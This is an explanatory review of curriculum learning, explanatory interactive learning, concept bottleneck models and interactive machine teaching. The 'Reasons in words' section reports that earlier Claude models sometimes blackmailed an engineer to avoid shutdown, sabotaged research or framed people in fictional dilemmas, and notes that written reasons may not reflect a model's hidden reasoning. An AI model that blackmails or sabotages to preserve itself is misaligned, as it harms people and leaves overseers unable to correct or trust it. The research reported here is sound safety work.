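By this measure, problems of medium difficulty are the most useful. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tested whether a model should keep training on them. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and regularly re-estimated each problem's difficulty from eight new answers. One plan used only medium problems, which the model got right three to five times out of eight. A staged plan started with easier problems, then moved to moderately hard ones (two to four right) and finally to harder ones (one to three right). The table gives averages over three runs.

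| Training plan | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.4% |
| Medium problems only | 64.5% |
| Easy-to-hard order fixed before training | 65.2% |
| Staged, up to moderately hard problems | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 further updates on harder problems | 64.1% |

The medium-only plan also selected problems by their current difficulty, but it gained almost nothing over ordinary training. This suggests that the staged plan's advantage came from the increase in difficulty. The staged plan beat ordinary training by 1.5 points, or about 19 of the 1,319 test questions, and scored higher in all three runs. The comparison is fairly strict on the staged plan, because Li and colleagues chose its model using separate monitoring problems but credited the first three plans with their best test score at any point. However, they used only one model and one set of problems.

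The difficulty of problems changed a lot during training. In a separate run, Li and colleagues followed 270 problems that started as medium, and only 56 were still medium at the end. Yet the fixed order, which ignored these changes, also beat ordinary training in all three runs. The overall ranking of problems stayed fairly similar, so outdated scores were still somewhat useful.

The small gains are unsurprising because the model already gave the right answer about 66% of the time at the start, on a representative sample of the training problems. A curriculum can help more when a learner almost never succeeds.

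### People who adjust the difficulty

Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, let people control the difficulty of three simulated tasks with sparse rewards. The learner had to cross a grid with obstacles, get over a wall, or steer a many-limbed crawler to a moving target. About ten times during training, at regular intervals, the user looked at the learner's progress and made the task easier, made it harder or left it alone.

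On a grid with five obstacles, learners that started with the full task had little chance of success. Those with a human guide learned to solve it, because the guide could begin with few obstacles and add more.

The wall task compared human guides with an automatic schedule that raised the wall at fixed intervals. The learner can jump a low wall directly, but it must find a box to climb on to get over a high one. The automatic schedule kept the task easy for the first 3 million of 5 million steps, and the learner became so used to jumping directly that it failed to adapt when it needed the box. Two learners with human guides did much better, but only one clearly beat a learner trained on the full task from the start. The other ended about level with it, so the choice of guide mattered.

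Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, but they don't give the number of users. The automatic schedule was also a weak comparison because it ignored the learner's progress. The researchers cite better automatic methods, including some in which a second program chooses tasks for the learner, but did not test them. The experiment therefore shows that a person who watches the learner can do better than a timed schedule. A program that tracks the learner's progress might also do better.

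The user participates substantially in training. The user can see how the learner is doing, and her decisions change what it learns. She has more control than an annotator who compares answers under someone else's rubric, although the researchers still chose the tasks and the rewards.

### A curriculum built into a game

Designers also order material for human learners, and a well-known example is the opening level of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* World 1-1 begins with open ground and a single enemy, then adds pipes, gaps and groups of enemies. Ponnock and Ho (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, tested whether this order also helps a program learn. They rebuilt the level as a grid, cut it into six segments, and compared the original order with its reverse and with ten random orders. In each run, the program played the whole level 10,000 times. A run counted as failed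 if the program won fewer than 10% of its last 500 games.

| Order of segments | Runs | Wins in the last 500 games | Failed runs | Games needed to reach a 50% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' order | 10 | 94.7% | 0 | 2,771 |
| Ten random orders | 50 (5 each) | 89.0% | 1 | 3,333 |
| Reversed order | 10 | 48.5% | 4 | 6,586 |

The program learned only at the end of each game, so when a game ended in the first segment, it learned nothing about the others. It also explored less over time, as its rate of random moves fell by 0.1% per game and reached its minimum after about 4,600 games. With an easy start, the program reached the rest of the level while it was still exploring widely. Reversing the order put the final staircase, two pipes and two enemies first, so many early games were short.

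The gap between the designers' order and the reversed one is large and statistically significant. The lead over random orders is less impressive, because the best random order won 95.2% of its games, slightly more than the designers' order. Only one run failed across the ten random orders, so nine of them had no failures. Ponnock and Ho's description of the designers' order as the only condition with no failed runs is therefore true only if the random orders count as one condition. The random order with the failed run won 64.5% of its games, although it differs from the best one only by a swap of two neighbouring segments in the middle. Five runs are too few to tell how much of that gap is chance.

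The designers' arrangements beat the average random arrangement by 5.7 points. None of the twelve conditions was an automatic curriculum, so nobody knows whether the designers would also beat a program that rearranged the segments according to the learner's results.

### People against automatic methods

Schoenegger and colleagues made a more direct comparison in language-model pretraining. One of their baselines was a human-designed order that ran from child-directed speech to books and other written English. For the RoBERTa-type model on the standard BabyLM text, this order improved on random order by 11.8 points, nearly as much as the best plan based on influence scores. Across all models and data sets, though, it generally did worse than influence-based plans that covered the full text in every pass.

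The human order differed from those plans in its schedule as well as its scores, moving from one source to the next without going back. When Schoenegger and colleagues used the influence scores in a similar one-way schedule, the results were also poor, and the worst Llama-type models fell three to five points below random order. The schedule therefore seems to have hurt the results more than the human judgement of difficulty did.

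No study here compares skilled people with a strong adaptive method on the same budget, so neither has been shown to design better curricula in general. But they seem fairly well suited to different parts of the work. People can decide what the learner should achieve, create easier versions of the task and notice when the next level needs a new skill, such as using the box. A program can track success rates on thousands of problems and adjust the pace.

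If the clinic trained a program to interview patients, the nurse could write practice cases, ranging from patients who describe their symptoms clearly to patients who hide the important one. The program could move on to harder cases once its success rate on the current kind was high enough. Before crediting the nurse's order with any improvement, the technician should train a second copy on the same cases in random order and tune the learning-rate schedule separately for each copy.

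## Explanations as a way to correct a model

If the clinic's classifier has learned to rely on the hour a message arrived, more labels from the same archive would only strengthen the mistake. The nurse could correct it more directly if the program showed her that it relied on the hour and let her mark it as irrelevant.

In this exchange, both the program and the nurse give explanations. The program's explanation shows why it gave an output, for example by listing the words that raised the score. The nurse explains why she wants a different output, or the same output for a different reason. Dix and colleagues list several forms a person's explanation can take. A recruiter can point to the table column she used or state a rule, such as "has a PhD". A doctor can rate the importance of each finding, perhaps 0.8 for a raised white blood cell count and 0.4 for fever. She can also name a feature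 that is not in the raw data, such as an irregular heart rhythm, or write her reason as a sentence.

Most of these reasons are local, meaning they hold for one case and others like it. The recruiter might choose one candidate for her publications and another for his years in industry, and a program that applied either reason to everyone would misjudge the other candidate. The time a message was sent doesn't matter for a prescription request, but it may matter when a patient writes at 3 a.m. that pain has kept her awake.

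Neither kind of explanation changes a model by itself. The technician has to turn the nurse's objection into new data, an extra term in the loss or an edited value. In explanatory interactive learning, this step is part of training. The program shows its prediction and its reasons, a person corrects either or both, and the program retrains. (Explanations can also guide a person's choice of feedback or help a decision-maker judge a single prediction, but these are separate uses.)

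### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the clinic's trained classifier has w₁ = 0.4, w₂ = 2 and b = −0.6. A message with two symptom words arrives at night. The classifier computes 0.4 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 0.6 = 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.90 that the message is urgent. The symptom words contributed 0.8 to this sum and the night arrival contributed 2.

"Urgent because of the chest pain and sweating" is a plausible explanation because a nurse might give the same one, but the faithful explanation, which reflects what the model computed, is "Urgent mainly because it came at night." The hour is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. If the program displayed the plausible explanation, the nurse would approve it and the model would keep using the shortcut.

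The clinic's classifier is interpretable because anyone can read the reasons for its predictions from three numbers. A large neural network is not interpretable, so developers usually add an explanation after training. One method is the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Another is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which alters parts of an input many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. That model's weights serve as the explanation.

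These added explanations can be unfaithful to the model. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that a network could predict the label from either. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network was relying on them. Input gradients revealed this, but the only feature LIME identified as important came from the tumour data.

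### Penalizing the wrong reason

Ross and colleagues add a person's objections to the loss. The person sets A_nd to 1 if feature d is irrelevant in example n, and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

L = Σₙ Σₖ −y_nk ln ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ ln ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of that class. The second term sums the squared input gradient of the log probabilities over every marked feature. The third is a common penalty on large parameters θ. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the two penalties.

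The clinic has two classes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the gradient for the hour is w₂(1 − 2p). When w₂ = 2 and p = 0.9, the gradient is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. The table compares this classifier with one that gives the message the same probability but relies more on symptoms.

| | Relies on the hour | Relies on symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂ and b | 0.4, 2 and −0.6 | 1.15, 0.5 and −0.6 |
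| Probability of urgency, message sent at night | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Penalty, before multiplying by λ₁ | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| Probability of urgency, same message sent by day | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Both classifiers have the same ordinary loss on this message, so the nurse's label can't separate them, but the penalty is lower for the one that would still work during the day.

λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-back data, but here those data contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it scores well. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal, which gives a λ₁ of about 0.04 for the first classifier and this one message. If λ₁ is far too large, the model does no better than guessing. One possible reason is that 1 − 2p is zero at p = 0.5, so a model can avoid the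 penalty by predicting 0.5 for every example.

The researchers tested the method on Decoy MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner of each image. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers penalized the network for relying on the patch, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without patches.

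Explanations can also reduce the number of labelled examples a model needs. On a set of small coloured images, a network without marked features needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy, but fewer than 100 when the researchers marked every pixel except the four corners as irrelevant. But a different set of marks lowered accuracy when there were few examples. Those marks steered the network towards a rule that was probably harder to learn.

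This kind of correction can only discourage a model from using a feature, which is sometimes the wrong remedy. Ross and colleagues describe an earlier model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to return to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but those patients had received better care. Penalizing the use of asthma would stop the model from treating it as a sign of lower risk, but would not teach it that asthma raises the risk. Ross and colleagues suggest extending the method so that a person can specify whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction.

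The penalty also acts only on slopes at the training examples. That is enough for the clinic's classifier, because its slope depends directly on w₂. But a neural network could have almost no slope at "day" and at "night" while its output still changes sharply between them, so a near-zero gradient at the training examples does not prove that the network has stopped using the shortcut.

### Adding counterexamples

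CAIPI, a method that Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced, corrects the model through its data. It extends the active-learning loop:

1. The program selects an unlabelled example and predicts its label.
2. LIME picks out the parts of the example that seem to have driven the prediction.
3. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, she marks the irrelevant parts.
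4. For each marked part, the program adds c copies of the example with the same label and that part randomized.
5. The program retrains and returns to step 1.

Suppose the clinic's archive holds 100 urgent messages, 90 of them sent at night, and 100 routine ones, 10 of them sent at night. Then 90% of the night-time messages are urgent. If the nurse marks the hour as irrelevant in every message and the program adds one copy of each with a random hour, that share falls to about 70%. With five copies of each, it falls to about 57%. If the program instead added one copy of each with day and night swapped, the share would fall to 50%, and the hour would no longer predict urgency.

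An advantage of counterexamples is that a false alarm from LIME wastes the nurse's time but teaches the program nothing untrue, as long as she is right that the hour doesn't matter. In that case, a copy of an urgent message with a different hour is still urgent. The greater danger is an explanation that leaves out the shortcut, because she then has nothing to correct. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) recounts Teso's own warning that CAIPI's explanations can be fragile and unfaithful. LIME can also give different explanations of the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts it picked out most often.

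They tested the counterexamples on a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing. Without corrections, a network scored 48% on the test images. With one counterexample for each training image, it scored 82%, and with more it passed the 85% the researchers obtained with the gradient penalty. This experiment left out the interactive part of CAIPI, since every training image received its counterexamples at once.

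The type of model also affects how much corrections help. In a second test, images followed two rules at once, and the corrections favoured one of them. The corrections had little effect on a classifier that could spread its weight over many features, but they clearly shifted a similar classifier that had to rely on only a few towards the intended rule.

### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck model has explanations built into it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the model into two parts:

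ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

In a concept bottleneck model, the first part, g, predicts a set of concepts ĉ that people have named, and the second part, f, computes the output ŷ from those concepts alone. One way to train both parts is to minimize the loss on the output plus λ times the loss on the concepts. A clinic's model might first predict whether a patient's message fits the concepts "possible heart symptom" and "asks for a renewal", and then use those predictions to compute its urgency. If g misses the heart symptom in "my left arm has gone heavy", a nurse can change that concept from 0 to 1, and f recomputes the urgency.

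Koh and colleagues tested this on knee x-rays, with arthritis graded from 0 to 3 and ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The typical error (root mean square) fell from a little over 0.4 to about 0.3 when they replaced two predicted concepts with the values radiologists had recorded.

Editing a concept corrects one prediction but doesn't change the model's parameters. The program will make the same mistake on the next case of a heavy left arm unless the developers save the nurse's corrections and train on them.

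The correction also works only if each concept means what its name suggests. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss very little weight on the x-ray task, replacing predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also acknowledges that its results depend heavily on this weight. Recovering concepts from a finished model is even harder. The best attempt on an ordinary x-ray model had a concept error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and gave no clear way to edit one concept alone.

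Koh and colleagues pasted birds of 200 species onto new backgrounds to create a shortcut that models could learn. Each species had its own type of background in training, but they shuffled the pairings for testing. The ordinary model identified 37% of the birds and the best bottleneck models 52%. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so it appears on many backgrounds and is less closely linked to any one of them. On unaltered photographs, the best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (80% compared with 83%).

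| Images | Planted shortcut | Ordinary training | With reasons supplied | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Grey patch | 55% | About 96% | The researchers marked the patches. |
| Clothing | Grey patch | 48% | 82% | A simulated user marked the patches, with one counterexample per image. |
| Birds | Background | 37% | 52% | The data set included concept labels, and nobody corrected the model. |

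All three papers simulated the person. Ross and colleagues knew where the patches were because they had put them there, Teso and Kersting assumed that every correction was right and complete, and Koh and colleagues looked up the true concepts. The results show that these methods can use perfect advice, which is necessary but not sufficient for learning from real people.

Evidence from real experts is mixed. In the breast cancer project, a pathologist pointed out the areas that mattered, but classification did not improve. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) cites two more encouraging studies. In one, lay users adapted spam filters, and in the other, scientists corrected models that relied on misleading features.

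### Reasons in words

People can put their reasons into a language model's training texts. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

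Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant that resisted temptation in similar dilemmas. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used transcripts in which the assistant more often discussed the ethics of its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of this training text lowered the rate to about 1%.

In a third set of texts, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas in which the AI itself had to act. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated test of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like those it was tested on, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus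 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

The experiments don't fully separate the effect of reasons from the effect of better writing, because the instructions that made the assistant discuss ethics may also have improved its answers in other ways. In the advice data, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution. Without this revision the rate was 19%, even though the answers were still advice about ethics, so reasons seem to help only when they are good.

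Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from question-and-answer versions of the same material, though the researchers warn that a model could learn to recite the principles without following them.

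In this method, people wrote the principles, and Claude wrote the dilemmas, answers and revisions. Nobody corrected the model's reasons case by case, as the nurse would in explanatory interactive learning. The reasons in the training texts were also explanations written for a user, not a record of the model's internal reasoning, so a model could learn to give admirable reasons that are plausible but not faithful.

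That risk may be growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more reasoning a model can do this way, the more its written explanations can leave out. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

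Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that training on some texts generalizes better than training on others on the tests they ran. But those experiments used older models, and Lindsey's more recent assessment suggests that written reasons have not solved the problem.

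### Do people notice the shortcut?

The nurse can object to the hour only if she realizes that the program uses it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) showed 200 people dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted shortcut. About half the participants had trained a model before. All of them rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

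Some participants saw only the predictions. Others also saw highlighted pixels, a ranking of named concepts by importance, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
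|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations raised some doubt about the faulty model, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. But a person who is merely unsure about a model can't say which feature to remove. Only participants who had both a warning and the ranking of concepts rejected the faulty model.

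Highlighted pixels can reveal a model's reliance on a hospital's tag only in an x-ray that has the tag, and a ranking of concepts can include the tag only if someone listed it. In separate tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that a blurred background was hard to detect even when they knew to look for it. Highlighting methods also tended to mark the tag when the model was ignoring it, which could lead a person to correct a fault that didn't exist.

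*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on how well they detect an unknown shortcut, and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. This conclusion concerns the information an explanation contains, whereas the ratings from Adebayo and colleagues' participants depended on what people did with that information. The safest use of explanations is to test suspicions that people already have. The clinic's staff could list features that should be irrelevant, such as the hour, the type of phone and the length of the message, and check each feature using messages that differ in it.

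### Are the corrections sound?

Pesenti and colleagues tested how well people correct explanations once they know what a good one looks like. In two experiments, 713 participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed what had led a classifier to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, and the researchers had placed the boxes.

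On average, participants' final boxes covered 75% to 78% of the correct area. In the first experiment, they covered 88% for easy images and 62% for difficult ones. Coverage was 80% when the original box was right and 69% when it was wrong, so people both missed errors and made some correct explanations worse.

Pesenti and colleagues were mainly interested in order effects, in which the sequence of examples sways people's judgement. An earlier study of a different task had found that people who saw a system succeed at first relied on it too much later. Their own experiments varied whether most errors came early or late, and found only small, inconsistent effects on the accuracy of corrections. In the first experiment, people who saw more errors early were slightly less likely to accept misplaced boxes on difficult images. A questionnaire showed no difference in their trust in the model.

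The larger problem is that ordinary corrections are incomplete, whatever the order. The grey patch in Decoy MNIST has 16 pixels of the same shade. A person who marked 69% of it would leave about five pixels unmarked, and any one of them is enough to identify the digit. The penalty would then probably do little to change the network's answers. Incomplete corrections might work better on less concentrated shortcuts, but Pesenti and colleagues trained no model on their participants' corrections, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

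### What replaces a shortcut

A model that can no longer use one feature has to find another, which may be no better. Ross and colleagues showed such a switch with small coloured images. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so a network could learn either rule. It consistently learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalized it for using the corners, it switched to the top row.

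The switch required marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some marked images, so a person doesn't have to annotate a whole data set. In this case both rules were valid. At the clinic, a classifier that can't use the hour might rely on the symptoms, or on the fact that urgent messages tend to come from phones.

Ross and colleagues turned this behaviour into a search method. They train a model, penalize the features it used most, train another, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then choose among models that rely on different features, which may be easier than spotting the fault in a single model. On the mixed flower and tumour data, later models did worse on the training data but better on the test data, although nobody had marked the flower measurements as irrelevant. On the digits,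 the second model had already stopped relying on the decoy patches, but by the last round some models were using them again. So penalizing more features is not always better, and someone has to inspect the model again after every correction.

### How correcting a model affects trust

Explanations can change how much people trust a model even when its predictions stay the same. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions with identical predictions, which were wrong at first and right by the end. Without explanations, six of the 17 believed that the system had learned the correct rule. When the explanations gradually came to match the rule, 11 believed this, and when they never matched, only two did. It was sensible for the students to take the explanations into account, but the sample is tiny and they only watched the training.

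*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) studied the people who give feedback. In the first of three experiments, 107 participants reviewed a face detector's results. Some only said whether each result was right, and others also corrected the boxes around faces. The researchers told some participants that the system was learning from their answers, but its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

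Participants who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues summarize the experiment as showing lower trust and perceived accuracy. Neither difference was statistically significant in their analysis, though perceived accuracy came close. An earlier version of the study found both effects. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference.

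The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could edit the program's list of the five words that mattered most. Editing had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think that redrawing a box draws attention to an obvious mistake, whereas choosing important words is partly a matter of opinion and feels more like shaping the system. Their explanation is reasonable, but the tasks also differed in material and length, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of subjectivity.

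In all three experiments, participants misjudged the model's progress. They thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, but the accuracy of both stayed the same. A nurse's impression that the program has improved since she began correcting it is therefore weak evidence that her corrections worked. The technician would learn more from a test set in which urgent and routine messages are equally likely to arrive at night.

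## Using explanation, feedback and curriculum together

A test in which urgent and routine messages are equally likely to arrive at night can check the nurse's last correction, and the errors the classifier still makes suggest what she should teach next. Some researchers have proposed joining explanation, curriculum and feedback in a loop. An explanation shows the teacher what the model has missed, she chooses the examples it should see next, and her feedback on its new outputs shows whether those examples helped.

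Ramos, Meek and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive machine teaching*, describe this kind of repeated process, in which a person teaches the machine. In each cycle, the teacher plans what the model should see, explains what she knows about the subject, and reviews what the model has learned. The model's own explanations are useful mainly in the review. The plan changes after every review, unlike a curriculum that a developer fixes in advance. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) adds that the teacher learns too, because she can see from the immediate results which examples are useful.

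### One pass through the cycle

Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, used a system called Sprite, which trains image models on video. One classifier sorts frames from a hospital building site by how large the worker appears (small, medium, large or no worker). A separate detector draws a box around each worker it finds. One pass could go as follows:

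1. **Review.** The teacher displays both models' outputs along the video's timeline. In one stretch, the classifier's top score drops to between 0.4 and 0.7 and its label switches between "small" and "large". She opens the frames and sees medium-sized workers.
2. **Plan.** She looks for more frames with medium-sized workers, preferably in different light and against different backgrounds.
3. **Explain.** She labels them "medium". She may be unable to add a reason, since, as Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, people who teach object detectors can often supply only labels.
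4. **Review again.** The classifier retrains, and she checks it on frames she has held back. Suppose it now gets 80 of 100 medium-sized workers right, up from 50. She also has to check the small and large ones, because a classifier that called every worker medium would do even better on the first test.

The detector is useful because it can expose mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, which checking only low scores would miss. If the classifier gives "no worker" a score of 0.98 and the detector finds a worker, at least one of them is wrong.

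Song and colleagues tested the review step with 20 employees of a large technology company. All of them searched for the models' mistakes using database queries, and half also had the timeline and a chart comparing two models. With 20 minutes per task, the group with the visual tools found an average of 20 classifier mistakes for each of 11 types of error, while the other group found 6. The group with the visual tools also reported less mental effort.

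The count probably overstates the benefit, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and the timeline makes it easy to collect many at once. The researchers left out retraining to keep the sessions short, so nobody knows whether the extra images would have improved the classifier. *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching* (Taneja, Sikka and Goel, 2022) describes an earlier result that gives some reason to doubt it. Ramos and colleagues built expert teachers' habits into an assistant for beginners. Teachers who had it were less frustrated and exhausted, but their models were no better.

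### Showing annotators the model's reasons

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to judge from census details whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, and retrained the model after every answer. As in ordinary active learning, the algorithm selected the cases with the least certain predictions. One group saw only the person's details, a second also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. The second group let the researchers separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

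The analysis included 36 participants, 12 per group. Each answered 20 questions for a new model and 20 for one that had already learned from 200 correct answers.

| What annotators saw | New model's accuracy after 20 answers | Experienced model's accuracy after 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 67.0% | 80.4% |
| Details and prediction | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Details, prediction and reasons | 64.0% | 80.3% |

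The groups' models did not differ significantly in how much they improved. Twenty more answers changed the experienced model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points in any group, so there was little difference between groups to detect. The model's questions were also so hard that people answered only 54% to 59% of them correctly.

The reasons did affect trust. People who saw them rated their trust in the new model at 2.4 out of 5 and in the experienced one at 3.0, whereas people who saw only the details gave both models about 3. The explanations improved calibration, the match between trust and a model's quality, mostly by making people warier of the new, weaker model. Better calibration could help a teacher decide when to stop.

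The effects of explanations depended on the person. Seeing the reasons for a prediction, rather than the prediction alone, helped people who had done well in practice rounds label more accurately, but made those who had done badly more likely to accept a wrong prediction (an anchoring effect). Explanations increased reported workload only among people with some knowledge of AI, and lowered satisfaction only among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Each group had only 12 people, so each of these findings depends on a handful of participants.

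The explanations also changed the feedback people gave. Without them, most comments were about the person's job, but with them people objected to particular weights, for example "Too much weight put into being married". In 81 of the 258 comments on the explanations, people asked for a weight to change, and in 28 they asked to remove, reverse or add a feature. But the model was retrained only on the labels, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when annotators can correct a model's reasons as well as see them.

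### Letting the teacher choose after an overview

In explainable active learning, the algorithm selects which cases the person sees, and this can make a model look better than it is. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call this problem narrative bias. They made a data set with 100 red points in 25 small clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. A classifier trained on about ten examples had found only a few of the red clusters and predicted blue with high confidence everywhere else. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting points at the edges of the clusters already found. As the classifier improved there, a person watching its predictions and explanations would have concluded that it worked well everywhere.

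Their alternative, explanatory guided learning, begins with a global explanation, a simplified summary of the whole model. The person reads the summary to find a region where the model seems wrong and supplies an example from it. The model retrains, the program updates the summary, and the cycle repeats. At the clinic, the summary might include the rule "messages without symptom words are routine". That rule could immediately remind the nurse of the patient who described a heart attack in mild words. Uncertainty sampling might never have shown her that patient's message.

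In the experiment, explanatory guided learning found red clusters that uncertainty sampling missed, but the teacher was a simulation with an unrealistic advantage. Its choice of region ranged from random to the one with the most mistakes, but within the region it always picked a point that the classifier had got wrong. A real teacher has to find the mistake herself. The summary also divided the data into only ten regions, too few to give each of the 25 red clusters its own entry, so a person could easily read "blue" for a region and see nothing wrong. The method is a sensible answer to narrative bias, but it needs to be tested with people.

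### Telling the teacher what to demonstrate

A more limited explanation can simply name what the model is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, used this idea to teach a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The mug should stay upright and close to the table, and away from people and a laptop. If the mug's distance from the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the mug. Merker and colleagues express this ambiguity by giving the probability of a demonstrated motion τ as

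P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) measures feature i of the motion, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it while demonstrating. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability, so if it is zero, the demonstrations can't show whether she didn't care about the feature or didn't pay attention to it.

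The proposed method looks for features that vary unusually widely, then produces a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations. When it learns from these demonstrations, it assumes the person paid close attention to the named feature and little to the others.

Twelve people tried three versions on a real robot, giving three demonstrations for each of two tasks. In one version they received no guidance, in another they watched the robot carry out its current plan, and in the third they read a message naming the neglected feature. The researchers measured how well the motions favoured by the learned reward served the true goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.021 after the message, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot.

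The difference is statistically significant, but better demonstrations alone don't explain it. When Merker and colleagues left out the assumption about attention, the score after the message fell by 0.017, much as in the other two conditions. When they applied the assumption to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The message probably helped mainly by specifying how the learning algorithm should interpret what the person did next. That is still useful, because without a message the robot can't determine which feature the person has in mind.

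Most participants said they had emphasized the feature the message named, whereas after watching the robot they often misjudged which feature was the problem. The message didn't significantly reduce their workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it. The researchers made sure it always named the right feature, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

### When machines teach people

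Some experiments reverse the roles and use machine learning to teach people. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people to sort fruit by weight using a balance. Half first learned to merge two sorted rows into one, a step in an efficient sorting method, and then practised sorting. The other half practised sorting first. In each half, some people also saw explanations of merging, in words and pictures, based on rules a program had learned.

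The analysis covered the 79 of 124 participants who scored close to the average on a reasoning test. People who learned merging first did significantly better on the final sorting test. The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores, and they didn't increase the benefit of learning merging first. Among the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used merge sort rose from two to nine, while those who learned merging first with explanations moved towards quick sort instead.

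Timing may account for part of the order effect. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who practised sorting first had a lesson on merging between that practice and the test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully rule out a recency effect.

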